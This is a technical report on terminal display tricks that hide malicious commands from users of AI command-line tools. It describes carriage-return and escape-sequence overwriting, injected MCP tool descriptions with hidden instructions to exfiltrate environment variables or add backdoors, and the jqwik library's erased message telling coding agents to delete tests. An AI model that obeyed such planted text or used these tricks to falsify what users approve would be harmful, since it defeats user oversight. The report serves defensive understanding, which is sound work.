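# How terminal display tricks can hide malicious commands from users of AI command-line tools

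## How does a command get from an AI tool to the screen and to the shell?

An AI command-line tool is a terminal program in which a language model proposes or runs shell commands and edits files. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The shell takes a line of text such as `ls`, finds the program it names and starts it, normally with all the user's permissions. A wrong command can therefore delete the user's files or send them elsewhere, so the tools can first show an approval prompt, which displays the proposed action and asks the user to allow or refuse it.

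Terminal display tricks leave that prompt in place but make the text on the screen differ from the command that runs. A person can therefore read the prompt carefully, judge the command harmless and unknowingly approve a different one. Some tricks use control characters, which make the terminal do something, such as return to the start of the line, instead of printing a symbol. Others need only a long run of spaces.

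### One turn of the tool

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's tool runs, and the other tools run much the same one. The program combines the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools into one input and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running `ls`. In the second case, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, the model requests `cat README.md`, and the program includes the file's text in the next input.

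The model only produces text, and the program around it decides what to do with that text. As part of that decision, the program checks the command against an allowlist, a list of commands it may run without asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code compares the command with the user's deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. It runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without a prompt. When `&&` joins two commands, it checks each one separately. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* describes similar rules for Gemini CLI, which can match the opening characters of a command.

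Tools differ in how often they then ask the user for approval. By default, Gemini CLI requires explicit approval for every shell command the model requests, according to Google's *Execute shell commands*. In the configuration OpenAI calls `on-request`, Codex CLI works inside a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach) and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Claude Code used to ask before most commands. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been moving it to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic now lists this as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. Users can still choose manual mode, and an explicit ask rule still forces a prompt.

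### Two paths for one command

Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt that Claude Code displays in manual mode for `npm test`, a harmless command that runs a JavaScript project's tests. The prompt has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, a line stating that the command requires approval, and a question with options such as "Yes" and "No".

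To display the command on the screen, the tool places the eight characters of `npm test` among its own words, and may wrap or cut them to fit the window. It sets colour and position with escape sequences, which are runs of characters that carry a display instruction. It then writes everything as one stream to the terminal emulator, the program that turns the stream into the text a person sees in a terminal window. The emulator cannot distinguish the escape sequences the tool added from any that were already in the command.

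The other copy takes a shorter route. Gemini CLI, for one, hands the string to `bash -c`, or to PowerShell on Windows. The shell splits `npm test` at the space and starts `npm` with the single argument `test`. Window width and colour play no part in this. For `npm test` the two copies agree, because all eight characters are printable and they fit on a line. (The prompt still does not show what the project's test script does, since `npm` looks that up in a file. A truthful display leaves that problem where it was.)

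Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build their own programs on the same software, includes a sample function that sends a command to both the screen and the shell. The function receives the model's request, which for a shell command has a `command` field, a `description` and a `timeout`. It prints the command and description to the terminal, waits for the user to type "y", and then returns the same input for execution. It prints the command exactly as it arrived, without sanitising it (removing control characters or making them visible). For a file write, the same function prints the whole request as a structured record, a format in which Python and JavaScript show most control characters as visible codes. The shell command, arguably the riskier of the two, therefore gets less protection. Developers copy sample code like this, though a finished tool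 may well do more.

A second sample in the guide changes the other copy, the one that goes to the shell. It replaces `/tmp` with `/tmp/sandbox` in the command after the user approves it and before it runs. The change is meant to be protective, but the string that runs is not the one the user approved.

The central problem is that the user is the only checker in the chain who has to rely on the displayed text, while the system runs the executed command, which is the exact string or argument list that the tool hands over. Allow and deny rules have other weaknesses, but cursor movements don't affect them because the program matches them against the command string.

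### Who writes the words in the prompt

An approval prompt combines text from several sources. The tool's maker writes the fixed wording, and outsiders can influence all the rest.

| Part of the prompt | Who writes it | How an outsider can influence it | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | The model | By planting instructions in material the model reads | Runs it |
| One-line description | The model | By planting instructions in material the model reads | Only displays it |
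| Tool title | Whoever supplies the tool | Directly, by supplying the tool | Only displays it |
| File path | The model, often copying a name already on disk | By planting instructions, or by naming a file the user downloads | Opens or changes the file |

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the model reads and that the model then treats as an instruction. It works because the model's input is one long text. Language models follow instructions they find in content, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has put into a web page, an email or a calendar event, as a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains. In Bolin's example, the README would be enough, because its text enters the model's input and may influence the next command the model proposes. The blog post also mentions a demonstration in which researchers used the description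 field of a calendar event, a connection to the calendar and a tool that could run code on the user's machine.

The description in an approval prompt deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the model writes it and the shell never receives it. Google's documentation for Gemini CLI defines `command` as the exact shell command to execute and `description` as a brief text shown to the user for confirmation. The model fills in both fields, so a model under an attacker's influence can describe any command as "Run the test suite". *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) centers on this problem and argues that the human approves a summary the agent writes, not the action. The paper calls the missing property consent integrity, which means that the prompt shows the approved action truthfully and that this action is the one that runs. The argument is slightly overstated as an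 account of every current tool, since Claude Code's prompt prints the command beside the description. The user can therefore check the command itself, provided that the screen displays it faithfully.

Tool titles come from outside programs, called servers, that supply AI tools with additional tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Codex lists a server's tools to the model alongside its own shell tool, but its sandbox covers only the shell tool. Under the MCP specification, a server gives each tool a name, an optional title for display and an optional description. The specification recommends that names contain only unaccented letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, but it recommends no such limit for titles.

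The people who wrote the standard disagreed about whether that matters. The blog post treats a title as "just a display name", useful even from an untrusted server, with a bad display name as the worst outcome. Basil Hosmer had argued during the original review that programs should ignore everything of this sort from untrusted servers, including the title. A flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, supports Hosmer's view. According to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 &lt; 2026.3.25*, a security advisory that rates the flaw as medium severity, a malicious tool title could carry control sequences, which a terminal acts on instead of displaying as text, into OpenClaw's approval prompts and so change what the user saw there.

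An MCP server can also affect whether a prompt appears. It may attach a hint that a tool is read-only, and a program that relies on the hint may skip the confirmation. The specification requires programs to treat such hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, according to the blog post, most programs treat any server the user has installed as trusted.

### Before, after and out of sight

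Most discussion of display tricks concerns the moment before approval, when they can lead the user to approve the wrong command. The same characters can also mislead at two other moments.

After a command runs, a record of it remains in the scrolling transcript or a log file. The OpenClaw flaw affected the permission logs as well as the prompts. A misleading record cannot cause the action it misreports, but it can keep the user from noticing or undoing that action, or from stopping the next one. Misleading records matter more than they did a year ago because more commands now run without a prompt, and the record is the only place the user sees those commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and auto mode has since removed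 most of the remaining prompts.

The display can also mislead the user earlier, when the model reads a tool's output. The program appends that output to the model's input as characters. If it also prints the output, the terminal emulator interprets it, so an instruction to erase a line or hide text changes only the screen, and the words stay in the model's input. A user who watches `cat README.md` scroll past may therefore see an ordinary file while the model receives an extra paragraph. The user isn't approving a command yet, but the hidden text may lead the model to propose a malicious one, and the person best placed to object has seen nothing odd. In auto mode, Anthropic uses a separate check that screens incoming content for attempts to hijack the model and adds a warning to the model's input when it finds one. The warning helps the model but doesn't change what the user sees.

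### CWE-150 and CWE-451

Security advisories classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Two of its entries cover most of the flaws relevant here.

MITRE's *CWE-150* describes a product that passes input from one component to another without neutralising characters that the receiver could interpret as escape, meta or control sequences. Here the receiver is the terminal emulator. MITRE traces the problem back to at least 1994 and notes a wave of research in the early 2000s. In April 2026 it revised the entry to cover language models, with an example in which a model's output carries escape codes to a user's terminal. The entry warns that such codes can move the cursor, clear the screen and draw fake prompts.

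MITRE's *CWE-451* describes an interface that does not properly represent critical information, which lets someone obscure or spoof the information or its source. The forms MITRE lists include truncation that cuts off the dangerous end of long text, extra whitespace that pushes that end out of view, one element covering another, and letters from different alphabets that look alike.

CWE-150 covers a fault in how a program handles data, while CWE-451 covers a result on the screen. A control sequence in a tool title or a command falls under CWE-150, and if it changes what the user reads at the prompt, CWE-451 applies too. Control characters in a log also fall under CWE-150, and MITRE cites older cases of this. Padding, truncation and lookalike letters need no control sequence and fall under CWE-451 alone. A false description in plain words can fairly be classed the same way. Output that only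 the model can read is harder to classify. CWE-150 applies if control sequences hide the text, but neither entry gives much guidance on cases where a machine reads the text and acts on it.

The labels on published advisories don't reliably show how common each failure is. MITRE considers CWE-451 too broad, wants to break it up, and asks people to look for a narrower entry before using it. VulnCheck filed the OpenClaw flaw under CWE-150 only, although the harm it describes is a falsified display.

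Both entries cite the same case, which involves both weaknesses. An application asked the user's permission to open a file. It removed escape sequences from the file name shown in the dialog, but not from the name it then used. The cleaned name could be that of a different file, so the user might grant access to the wrong one.

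## How can control characters change what a terminal shows?

A terminal receives text and display instructions in the same stream, which engineers call in-band signalling. If a command contains the characters that mean "go up two lines", the terminal moves the cursor up two lines, regardless of who put them there.

The design comes from hardware terminals, each a screen and keyboard at the end of a cable that carried everything. In his 2023 conference talk *Terminally Owned*, the engineer David Leadbeater dates the escape character to the first ASCII standard, 60 years earlier, and some codes still in use to standards from the 1970s. Modern emulators imitate those machines in software, mostly the VT100 and its successors from Digital Equipment Corporation.

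### The grid and the cursor

A terminal window is a grid of cells. Each cell holds one character, its text and background colours, and a few attributes such as bold. The emulator tracks the cursor, which marks where the next character will go, and the colours that character will have.

The terminal processes the stream one character at a time. A printable character goes into the cell under the cursor, in the current colours, and the cursor moves one cell to the right. A control character prints nothing and may move the cursor, while an escape sequence can also change the colours or empty some cells. A new character replaces any character already in its cell. The grid does not keep the old contents, so the user sees only the last thing written to each cell.

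### C0, C1, CSI and OSC

Control characters occupy two ranges of character codes, C0 (0 to 31) and C1 (128 to 159), according to *XTerm Control Sequences* (Moy, Gildea and Dickey, 2025), the reference manual for xterm, a long-lived terminal emulator whose behaviour many others copy. C0 includes the carriage return, backspace, tab, line feed, bell and ESC (code 27), which begins most escape sequences. Each C1 control is a single-character version of an instruction that can also be written as two characters starting with ESC.

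Most of the escape sequences that matter here take one of two forms:

| Form | How it is built | What it mostly does |
|---|---|---|
| CSI (Control Sequence Introducer) | ESC, a left square bracket, optional numbers, and a final character that selects the function | Moves the cursor, sets colours, erases cells |
| OSC (Operating System Command) | ESC, a right square bracket, a number, a semicolon, some text, and a terminator | Sets the window title, writes to the clipboard, attaches a link |

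Once an escape sequence begins, the emulator treats the characters that follow as part of it until the sequence is complete or an illegal character appears. The emulator doesn't display the characters in the sequence, but if it mishandles one, a stray `[` and some numbers can be left on the screen.

The C1 range causes trouble with UTF-8, the usual text encoding, because UTF-8 uses the same byte values inside ordinary characters. Xterm decodes the text once and does not act on any C1 control that appears in the result. But Kitty, WezTerm and emulators built on the VTE library, such as GNOME Terminal, accept C1 controls by default, according to Leadbeater's write-up on dgl.cx, which recommends against using them with untrusted data. On those emulators an escape sequence can begin without ESC, so *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, a post about Claude Code by the security firm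 Trail of Bits, is slightly wrong to state that every sequence modern terminals recognise starts with ESC.

### One harmless line over another

The simplest display trick needs only a carriage return, not an escape sequence. A carriage return moves the cursor to the start of the line without erasing anything. For example, a row ten cells wide might receive 17 characters: `ls notes`, a carriage return, and `ls music`. Both commands list the contents of a folder. In the table, a dot stands for a blank cell.

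| Characters received so far | The row on the screen | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| `ls notes` | `l s · n o t e s · ·` | cell 9 |
| `ls notes`, return | `l s · n o t e s · ·` | cell 1 |
| `ls notes`, return, `ls m` | `l s · m o t e s · ·` | cell 5 |
| `ls notes`, return, `ls music` | `l s · m u s i c · ·` | cell 9 |

The left column only grows, because nothing removes `ls notes` from the stream. A program that receives the stream as a string gets all 17 characters, but the user sees only eight. The emulator goes through these steps far too quickly for anyone to notice that the screen briefly shows `ls motes`.

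The trick works cleanly here because the two commands have the same length. If the second had been `pwd`, which prints the name of the current folder, the row would have shown `pwdnotes`. When the second command is shorter, an attacker has to cover the leftover characters with spaces or erase them.

The screen also doesn't reliably show what a shell would do with the string. Bash does not treat a carriage return as the end of a command. It would read the return as part of a folder's name, so it would run neither `ls notes` nor `ls music` as the user understands them. A forger therefore needs a string that both looks right in the terminal and runs as intended in the shell. The dgl.cx write-up demonstrates this with backspaces, which move the cursor one cell to the left. Its one-line script appears on the screen as a command to print "good", but prints "evil" when it runs. The text that covers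 the real command on the screen comes after a comment mark, so the shell ignores it.

A viewer that prints control characters as visible symbols gives the game away. The standard Unix command `cat` does this with the option `-v`, and shows the example as:

`ls notes^Mls music`

In the output of `cat -v`, `^M` stands for the carriage return, which a user can type as Control-M, and `^[` stands for ESC. Leadbeater compares `cat -v` to a browser's "view source" function. It doesn't help with interactive programs, but many Unix systems have a `script` command that saves everything sent to the terminal in a file for later inspection.

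Ordinary tools differ in whether they show control characters as symbols or let them take effect. In *Weaponizing Plain Text*, the security researcher STÖK (2023) opened the same log file, which contained colour codes, in several tools. The text editors vim and nano showed the codes as symbols, while `cat`, `grep`, `tail` and `awk` passed them through and the terminal coloured the text. The page-by-page viewer `less`, which `git diff` uses by default, acts on backspaces, so a developer reviewing a change there can also miss text.

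Carriage returns and backspaces are easy to overlook in a defence built around ESC. MITRE recommends limiting a language model's output to printable characters and acceptable whitespace before it reaches a terminal, and gives the carriage return as an example of acceptable whitespace. A filter that allowed carriage returns on this basis would let `ls music` overwrite `ls notes` on the screen.

### What the other controls can do

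The other types of control characters act on the same grid or on something outside it. They differ in where the hidden text remains and in how much the attacker must know about the user's terminal.

| Family | What the user sees | Where the original remains | What the trick depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and concealment | A gap or a blank line | In the stream and in the cells | The background colour, or support for invisible text |
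| Cursor movement | Only the text written last | In the stream | Hitting the right cells and covering them all |
| Carriage return and backspace | Only the text written last | In the stream | Covering every cell on that line |
| Erasing | Blank space | In the stream, sometimes in the scrollback | The user not noticing that text has gone |
| Hyperlink | The label | The address is in the stream and in the terminal's memory | Link support, and a click |
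| Clipboard writing | Nothing until the next paste | In the stream, in encoded form | The terminal's support and settings |
| Window title | A new title | In the stream | The user trusting the title bar |

#### Colour and concealment

Colour is the least reliable way to hide text, because it depends on the user's theme. Trail of Bits hid a sentence by printing it in white on the default background, which its post describes as white in most terminals. But many developers use a dark background, where white text would be easy to read. An attacker can instead set the text and its background to the same colour, but this leaves a coloured bar if the rest of the terminal is a different colour.

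A separate attribute makes text invisible on any theme, but only some emulators support it. The main international standard for these codes has included it since its 1979 edition. In both cases the characters are still in their cells, so selecting and copying the apparently empty area will usually recover them.

#### Cursor movement and erasing

Cursor movement is more powerful than a carriage return because it can reach other lines. Control characters in the command can move the cursor up into the tool's own text, so that whatever prints next overwrites the heading, the description or the question. The fake prompts that MITRE warns about depend on this ability.

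It also requires some luck. Moving the cursor up two lines reaches the right place only if the text above takes up two rows, and a long command that fills two rows in a wide window may fill four in a narrow one. Moving it to a fixed row and column avoids that problem, but the forger must then know where in the window the prompt will appear. A forger who misjudges the position produces a visibly garbled prompt, which ought to make the user refuse.

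An attacker who erases the old text doesn't need to cover it exactly. Xterm has instructions to clear a whole line or just the part to the left or right of the cursor, and to clear the whole screen or just the part above or below the cursor. A screen that suddenly goes blank looks odd, so Trail of Bits suggests that an attacker would print several empty lines after erasing the text, to make it look as though a long output had pushed the earlier text up.

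#### Links, the clipboard and the title bar

OSC sequences mostly don't change the text on the screen. A hyperlink sequence links text to a web address, as on a web page, and the text can show a different address. This can mislead a user who clicks on what looks like documentation before deciding whether to run a command, though it can't change how the command itself is displayed. In STÖK's version, the text looks like a link to a Microsoft help page, but the link points to a program on the user's computer.

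Terminals vary in their support for links. *Terminal DiLLMa* (2024), from the security blog Embrace The Red, found that Apple's Terminal did not make links clickable, and that the terminal inside the editor VS Code asked for confirmation before opening one. The developers of PuTTY, a widely used terminal program for Windows, list a request for the feature with the priority "never".

A control sequence that writes to the clipboard changes nothing on the screen. It carries encoded text, which the emulator decodes and puts on the clipboard. If the user pastes into a shell and the text ends with a newline, the shell may run it immediately. Embrace The Red found that most, but not all, of the terminals it tried removed the final newline. Xterm can also send the clipboard's contents to a program that requests them. According to the dgl.cx write-up, xterm allows this by default, but Debian, Red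 Hat and OpenBSD ship it with the feature off.

A window title sits outside the grid, and displaying it can at most support a falsehood shown elsewhere, for example by naming a sandbox that doesn't exist. But in the past, some emulators would also report the title back on request, sending it as if the user had typed it. Text that an attacker had put in the title could then reach the shell as input. This is in-band signalling in the other direction, since the emulator's replies and the user's keystrokes also share one stream.

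### When a tool draws its own screen

All of this assumes that the tool prints text straight to the terminal. Many programs instead draw a full-screen interface. Such a program keeps its own copy of the grid in memory, called a cell buffer. It sets the contents of each cell in the buffer, then sends the emulator the characters and cursor moves needed to make the window match.

If the program puts only printable characters into its buffer, and either drops each control character or replaces it with a visible symbol, a carriage return in a command cannot move the real cursor. This is because the program generates every cursor move itself.

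The program tmux, which runs several terminal sessions inside one window, instead interprets the incoming sequences and redraws the result. According to a comment in its source code, it stores a number for each hyperlink in the grid cell and keeps the identifier it received separate from the one it sends to the outer terminal. Text in one pane can't move the cursor into another pane, but it can still overwrite earlier text in its own pane, so `ls music` still covers `ls notes`.

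A cell buffer offers little protection if the program copies escape sequences into it along with the text, which a developer might do deliberately to preserve the colours in a command's output. The emulator then acts on sequences that the program treats as having no width, and the window no longer matches the buffer. The next full redraw may erase the forged text, but the user may have pressed "y" by then.

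### What scrollback and logs keep

Rows that move off the top of the window go into the scrollback, which stores them as they last appeared, not the stream that produced them. Scrolling up therefore won't bring back `ls notes`, because `ls music` replaced it before the row left the screen. Text that has already scrolled away is safer because cursor movements reach only the visible grid. But xterm has an instruction that erases the saved lines, and STÖK's slides list a similar one for iTerm2, a popular terminal emulator for macOS.

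Full-screen programs often leave even less behind. Moy and colleagues describe an alternate screen, a second grid that a program can switch to and clear when it starts. When the program exits, the emulator returns to the normal screen. An approval prompt drawn on the alternate screen usually disappears with it, so the user can't scroll up later to check what the prompt looked like.

A log of the raw stream is the best evidence of what happened because it keeps every character, but the reader has to open it in the right program. Vim shows the concealed command in full, whereas with plain `cat` the terminal emulator interprets the control characters and hides the command again. One of STÖK's examples is a log entry that moves the cursor to the top of the window and clears the screen, so the log appears to be erased each time someone displays it.

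### Before AI tools

People were misusing these controls long before language models could emit them. On the dial-up bulletin boards of the 1980s and early 1990s, they usually did so with an "ANSI bomb", a piece of text that exploited the MS-DOS screen driver's ability to reprogram keys. Palmer (1994) recalls in *ANSI Bombs*, a mailing-list post, that these were quite common several years earlier. He was replying to someone who had argued that plain text could not infect a computer. The sequence he remembered best put keystrokes into the keyboard buffer that closed the user's communications program and then formatted the hard drive. His remedy was a replacement driver that could not reprogram keys.

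Attackers later turned to log files. Web servers log the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker can put escape sequences in a request and wait for an administrator to read the log in a terminal. Moore (2003) described this risk in *Terminal Emulator Security Issues*, which opens with the disclaimer that there is "nothing new in this paper". He found that the Apache web server partly cleaned its access logs but still let escape characters into its error logs. An attacker could then use title reporting to place a command on the administrator's command line. The emulators Moore tested did not accept a carriage return in the title, so the administrator still had to press Enter. Moore suggested disguising the command with invisible text and a fake prompt to press Enter to continue. He found no way to hide the command in PuTTY, because the version he tested did not let him set the invisible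 attribute or the text colour.

By STÖK's account, researchers were still reporting log injection in 2010, in ten web server programs including nginx. Leadbeater's audit of terminal emulators in 2022 and 2023 led to ten entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, all for flaws that could let an attacker run code. *The Terminal Escapes* (2023), an account of the audit published by his employer, G-Research, describes one attack that started with a web request to Python's built-in test server. The server printed the request without removing control characters, and a flaw in iTerm2 turned part of it into keystrokes that stopped the server and ran commands in the developer's shell. Xterm's maintainers had fixed the same flaw in 2008 but had not updated the documentation, and developers of several other emulators reproduced the bug by following it.

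Leadbeater spoke about terminal emulators and STÖK about logs at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023. STÖK added newer features such as hyperlinks and clipboard writing to the old log attacks.

Researchers have long argued about who should fix this. Moore held the emulators responsible, since nobody can guarantee that every command-line program will clean its output. ush.it (2010), the site of the researchers behind the web server reports, agreed that the terminals were really at fault, but added that programs that fail to sanitise their output make the attack practical. When Leadbeater reported that a Windows tool for looking up internet addresses printed control characters unfiltered, Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability, according to G-Research.

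Moore's position is reasonable for attacks that turn displayed text into typed commands, and most emulators have switched title reporting off. It doesn't work for attacks that falsify the display, because emulators are supposed to move the cursor on request, and every full-screen program relies on this. Only the program that prints the text can identify which characters came from an untrusted source.

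Developers of new programs still overlook this problem. In March 2026, the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in an administration tool for the chat system Mattermost. Anyone who could post a message could include control sequences in it. When an administrator displayed the message in a terminal, those sequences could rearrange the screen, draw a fake prompt or replace the clipboard contents.

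## Where have control characters from outside reached the screens of AI tools?

Control characters from outside have reached the screens of AI tools through model answers, connected tools, test programs, folder names and the approval prompt itself. Most public cases are demonstrations, or flaws that researchers reported with no public sign that anyone had exploited them. The exception is a Java testing library whose maintainer released a version in May 2026 that printed a message to AI agents and erased it from the terminal before the user could read it.

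### Model output

A program that prints a language model's answer straight to the terminal passes on any control characters in it. In late 2024 the security researcher Leon Derczynski reported that many models can produce the ESC character. About a week later Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, investigated what an attacker could do with this finding.

Rehberger knew of two ways to make a model output the control character. He could ask for it directly, which sometimes took a couple of tries, or have the model run a short piece of code that printed it, which worked better with Google's Gemini. Late in his testing, he found that models can also read control characters. This made the attack more reliable, because an attacker could put the characters in a document and ask the model to repeat them.

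He then wrote a small Python program, `dillma.py`, which sent a file or web page to a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the answer. When he asked for a summary of a file that contained planted instructions, the answer made the terminal beep and display flashing, coloured text. A web page with planted instructions also made the terminal move the cursor and clear the screen.

Two further demonstrations showed ways to send data out. In one, the answer included a link whose address contained text from the conversation, so a click would have sent that text to the attacker. The other needed no click, because a control sequence made Apple's Terminal look up a domain name that could contain the data. Leadbeater had described that flaw the year before, and it still worked.

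Rehberger wrote the vulnerable program himself, so his tests showed that a model would output control characters, but not that any finished product printed a model's answers unfiltered. He reported no success rate, and because GPT-4o is several generations old, the tests can't show how likely a current model is to do the same.

The finding still matters for approval prompts, because the command shown in a prompt is also model output. A model may not need to produce an ESC character to put one in the prompt. Many tools receive the model's requests as JSON, a text format in which six ordinary characters can stand for ESC. The tool converts them to a real ESC when it decodes the request, before it displays the command.

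Claude Code can give its answers as JSON for other programs to read. JSON requires visible codes in place of ESC and the other C0 characters, but not in place of the C1 controls, which some emulators also obey. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has also written the C1 controls, the delete character and invisible formatting characters as visible codes since 26 October 2026. This protects a developer who looks at the raw JSON in a terminal. A program that decodes the JSON and prints the result still outputs the original characters, so it has the same problem as `dillma.py`.

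### Tool output

In the other cases the model didn't have to write any control characters. Someone else supplied them, and a program printed them.

Trail of Bits tested this in April 2025 with Claude Code version 0.2.76 and an MCP server of its own. The server had one tool, with a description worded as a compliance rule that required the model to call the tool before answering any question about programming, security or IT. The tool returned a few bland sentences about the user's Linux, Windows and Mac computers. One sentence, hidden in white text, gave the address of a server from which the Windows machine should download its Python packages.

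The user saw a harmless description with a gap in it, but the model also received the sentences hidden from the user. When the user asked a related question, the model recommended downloading packages from the attacker's server. The user would still have had to follow that advice or approve a command based on it. But the screen would not have shown where the server's address came from, and a developer might well have mistaken it for a company setting.

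Trail of Bits also wrote two texts for more ambitious attacks. The first contained an instruction to send out the user's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys, followed by cursor movements that covered the instruction with a fake report of a clean security scan. The second contained a request for a backdoor in the user's software and a control sequence that cleared the screen. Trail of Bits documented the model's response only to the white sentence, so these two texts show what an attacker could hide but not how Claude would have responded.

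Claude Code 0.2.76 did not filter tool descriptions either. The model can receive these descriptions before it calls any tool, so a server may influence the model without returning a result. Trail of Bits did not give the flaw a severity score or name a fixed version. It warned that other command-line tools might behave the same way, but tested only Claude Code.

It is unclear whether a current version would still hide the white sentence. Anthropic's changelog for autumn 2026 shows the company dealing with control characters one input at a time. For example, Claude Code's cloud sessions have a built-in substitute for GitHub's command-line program. Until a fix on 2 October 2026, the substitute sent control characters from file names and GitHub error messages to the terminal. So a new component had the same flaw eighteen months after the Trail of Bits test. The fix covers that component, not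 MCP descriptions and results in general.

Users can run a harmless check by connecting the tool to a test server that returns one word in red. If the word appears in red, control sequences from the server are reaching the terminal. If it appears in the normal colour, the tool removes at least colour codes, but it may let other controls through.

Meanwhile, the model reads more of what servers send. In October 2026, Anthropic doubled the default limit on the tool descriptions that Claude Code sends to the model up front, from 2,048 characters to 4,096. For descriptions the model looks up as needed, the limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384, which is more than most people will read even if every character is visible.

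### Program output

An AI tool also reads the output of the programs it runs, and any library those programs use can print text. One library, jqwik, did so deliberately. Java developers use it for property-based testing, in which the developer states a rule that the code should obey and the library tries many generated inputs to see if one breaks it.

On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link, the maintainer of the package `net.jqwik:jqwik-engine`, released version 1.10.0. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) explains that this version printed an instruction for AI coding agents to delete the user's jqwik tests and code, then erased the instruction from the terminal.

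The message was 68 characters long and had no line break after it, so the cursor stayed on the same row. The library then sent an instruction to erase that row, followed by a carriage return, and repeated both. In an ordinary terminal window, the message disappeared too quickly to read. In a window less than 68 columns wide, part of the message would have stayed visible, because it would have wrapped and the instruction erases only the cursor's row. Programs that captured the output as text did not carry out the erasure, so the message remained in the logs of automated build servers, the test panels of code editors, and the input of AI tools.

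Link left the code undisguised, naming the new method `printMessageForCodingAgents`, and the user guide later described the erasure as a courtesy to human readers. *protestware for coding agents* (2026), an analysis written three days after the release, notes that malicious packages normally hide their source code from people, whereas jqwik left the source in plain view and hid the output. Link considers generative AI unethical and called the message "openly communicated resistance". That description is hard to reconcile with Snyk's timeline, in which the release notes at first omitted the message and Link added it only after complaints.

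The developer Ramon Batllet found the message in an automated build log two days after the release. Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to a project's libraries, had just proposed the new version. Batllet took the library apart to confirm where the message came from, then reported it to jqwik and Anthropic.

There is no public report of an agent obeying the message. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* relays an Ars Technica report in which Batllet says Claude Code flagged it. According to Snyk, Claude Code flagged the message on the first test run, refused to act and traced the text to the library. One documented run with one agent is weak evidence about other agents. Snyk advises anyone who used an agent with version 1.10.0 to check the project's history for unexplained deletions.

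An approval prompt would have given the user only limited protection. If an agent had obeyed the message and proposed a command to delete the tests, the prompt could have displayed that command accurately. But the user would have seen an ordinary test run just before it and might have assumed that the model had a good reason. If a tool strips the erase instruction before showing the output, the message stays on the screen and the user can see what prompted the request.

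Existing security checks did not help. Scanners look for install scripts, network connections, file changes and disguised code, not plain print statements. The records of who built the package and from which source were in order because Link had built it in the normal way. Some projects pin a library to the fingerprint of one exact file, but *when the maintainer is the attacker* points out that this fails too, since the file was the official release.

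Version 1.10.1 changed the message to a milder instruction for agents not to use jqwik and to ignore its test results. The message stays visible unless the user turns on a setting that hides it. An agent that obeyed it would still disregard failing tests, and a developer might not notice for some time.

Snyk calls the release both a "supply chain weapon" and "not a real attack". It also notes that a maintainer's deliberate choice doesn't meet the criteria for a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Protest software was not new. In 2022 the maintainers of several JavaScript packages printed anti-war messages, and one package, node-ipc, overwrote files on computers with Russian and Belarusian IP addresses. Those messages were meant for people to read, and node-ipc did its damage directly, whereas the jqwik message could do damage only if an AI agent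 obeyed it. Whatever Link's motive, the jqwik message reached real projects whose developers had not agreed to a test, so it belongs with attacks seen in use.

### Names and metadata

File, folder and branch names look like facts about the user's own machine, so developers tend to print them without checking them. Claude HUD, a status display add-on for Claude Code, did this with the current folder and the web address of the current Git branch.

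The Claude HUD add-on turns the folder path and branch address into clickable links by writing a hyperlink sequence, which contains an address and a terminator that tells the terminal emulator where the address ends. According to VulnCheck's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks*, versions up to 0.0.12 inserted the folder path and branch address unchanged. If a folder's name contained the terminator, the emulator would end the address there and treat the rest of the name as new input, which could change colours, draw a fake prompt or write to the clipboard. Clicking one of the links could also send a request to the attacker's server.

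An attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-47090, without prompt injection or a mistake by the model. Linux and macOS allow control characters in folder names, so an attacker could put a folder with such a name in a downloadable archive and wait for someone to open it in Claude Code. VulnCheck credits Katriel Moses with the finding and rates the flaw low, at 2.4 out of 10. It identifies the fix by a code change, `234d9aa`, rather than a release number, so users of 0.0.12 need to check that their copy includes that change.

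A cautious user might prefer to switch links off. But until 30 October 2026, setting the variable `FORCE_HYPERLINK` to "false" in Claude Code turned them on.

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic tightened how Claude Code handles names in two other places. Claude Code can load skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. It now refuses to offer any skill whose file or folder name contains hidden characters or characters that reverse the direction of text until the user renames it. Claude Code also prints a command on exit that lets the user return to the session later. This command now contains the session's ID instead of its name, because someone who pasted the old command into a shell could have run whatever the name contained.

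### The approval prompt

The best precedent for a forged approval prompt comes from Deno, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Deno blocks a script from reading files or starting other programs unless the user agrees, so its prompt is a security barrier, much like the prompt in an AI tool.

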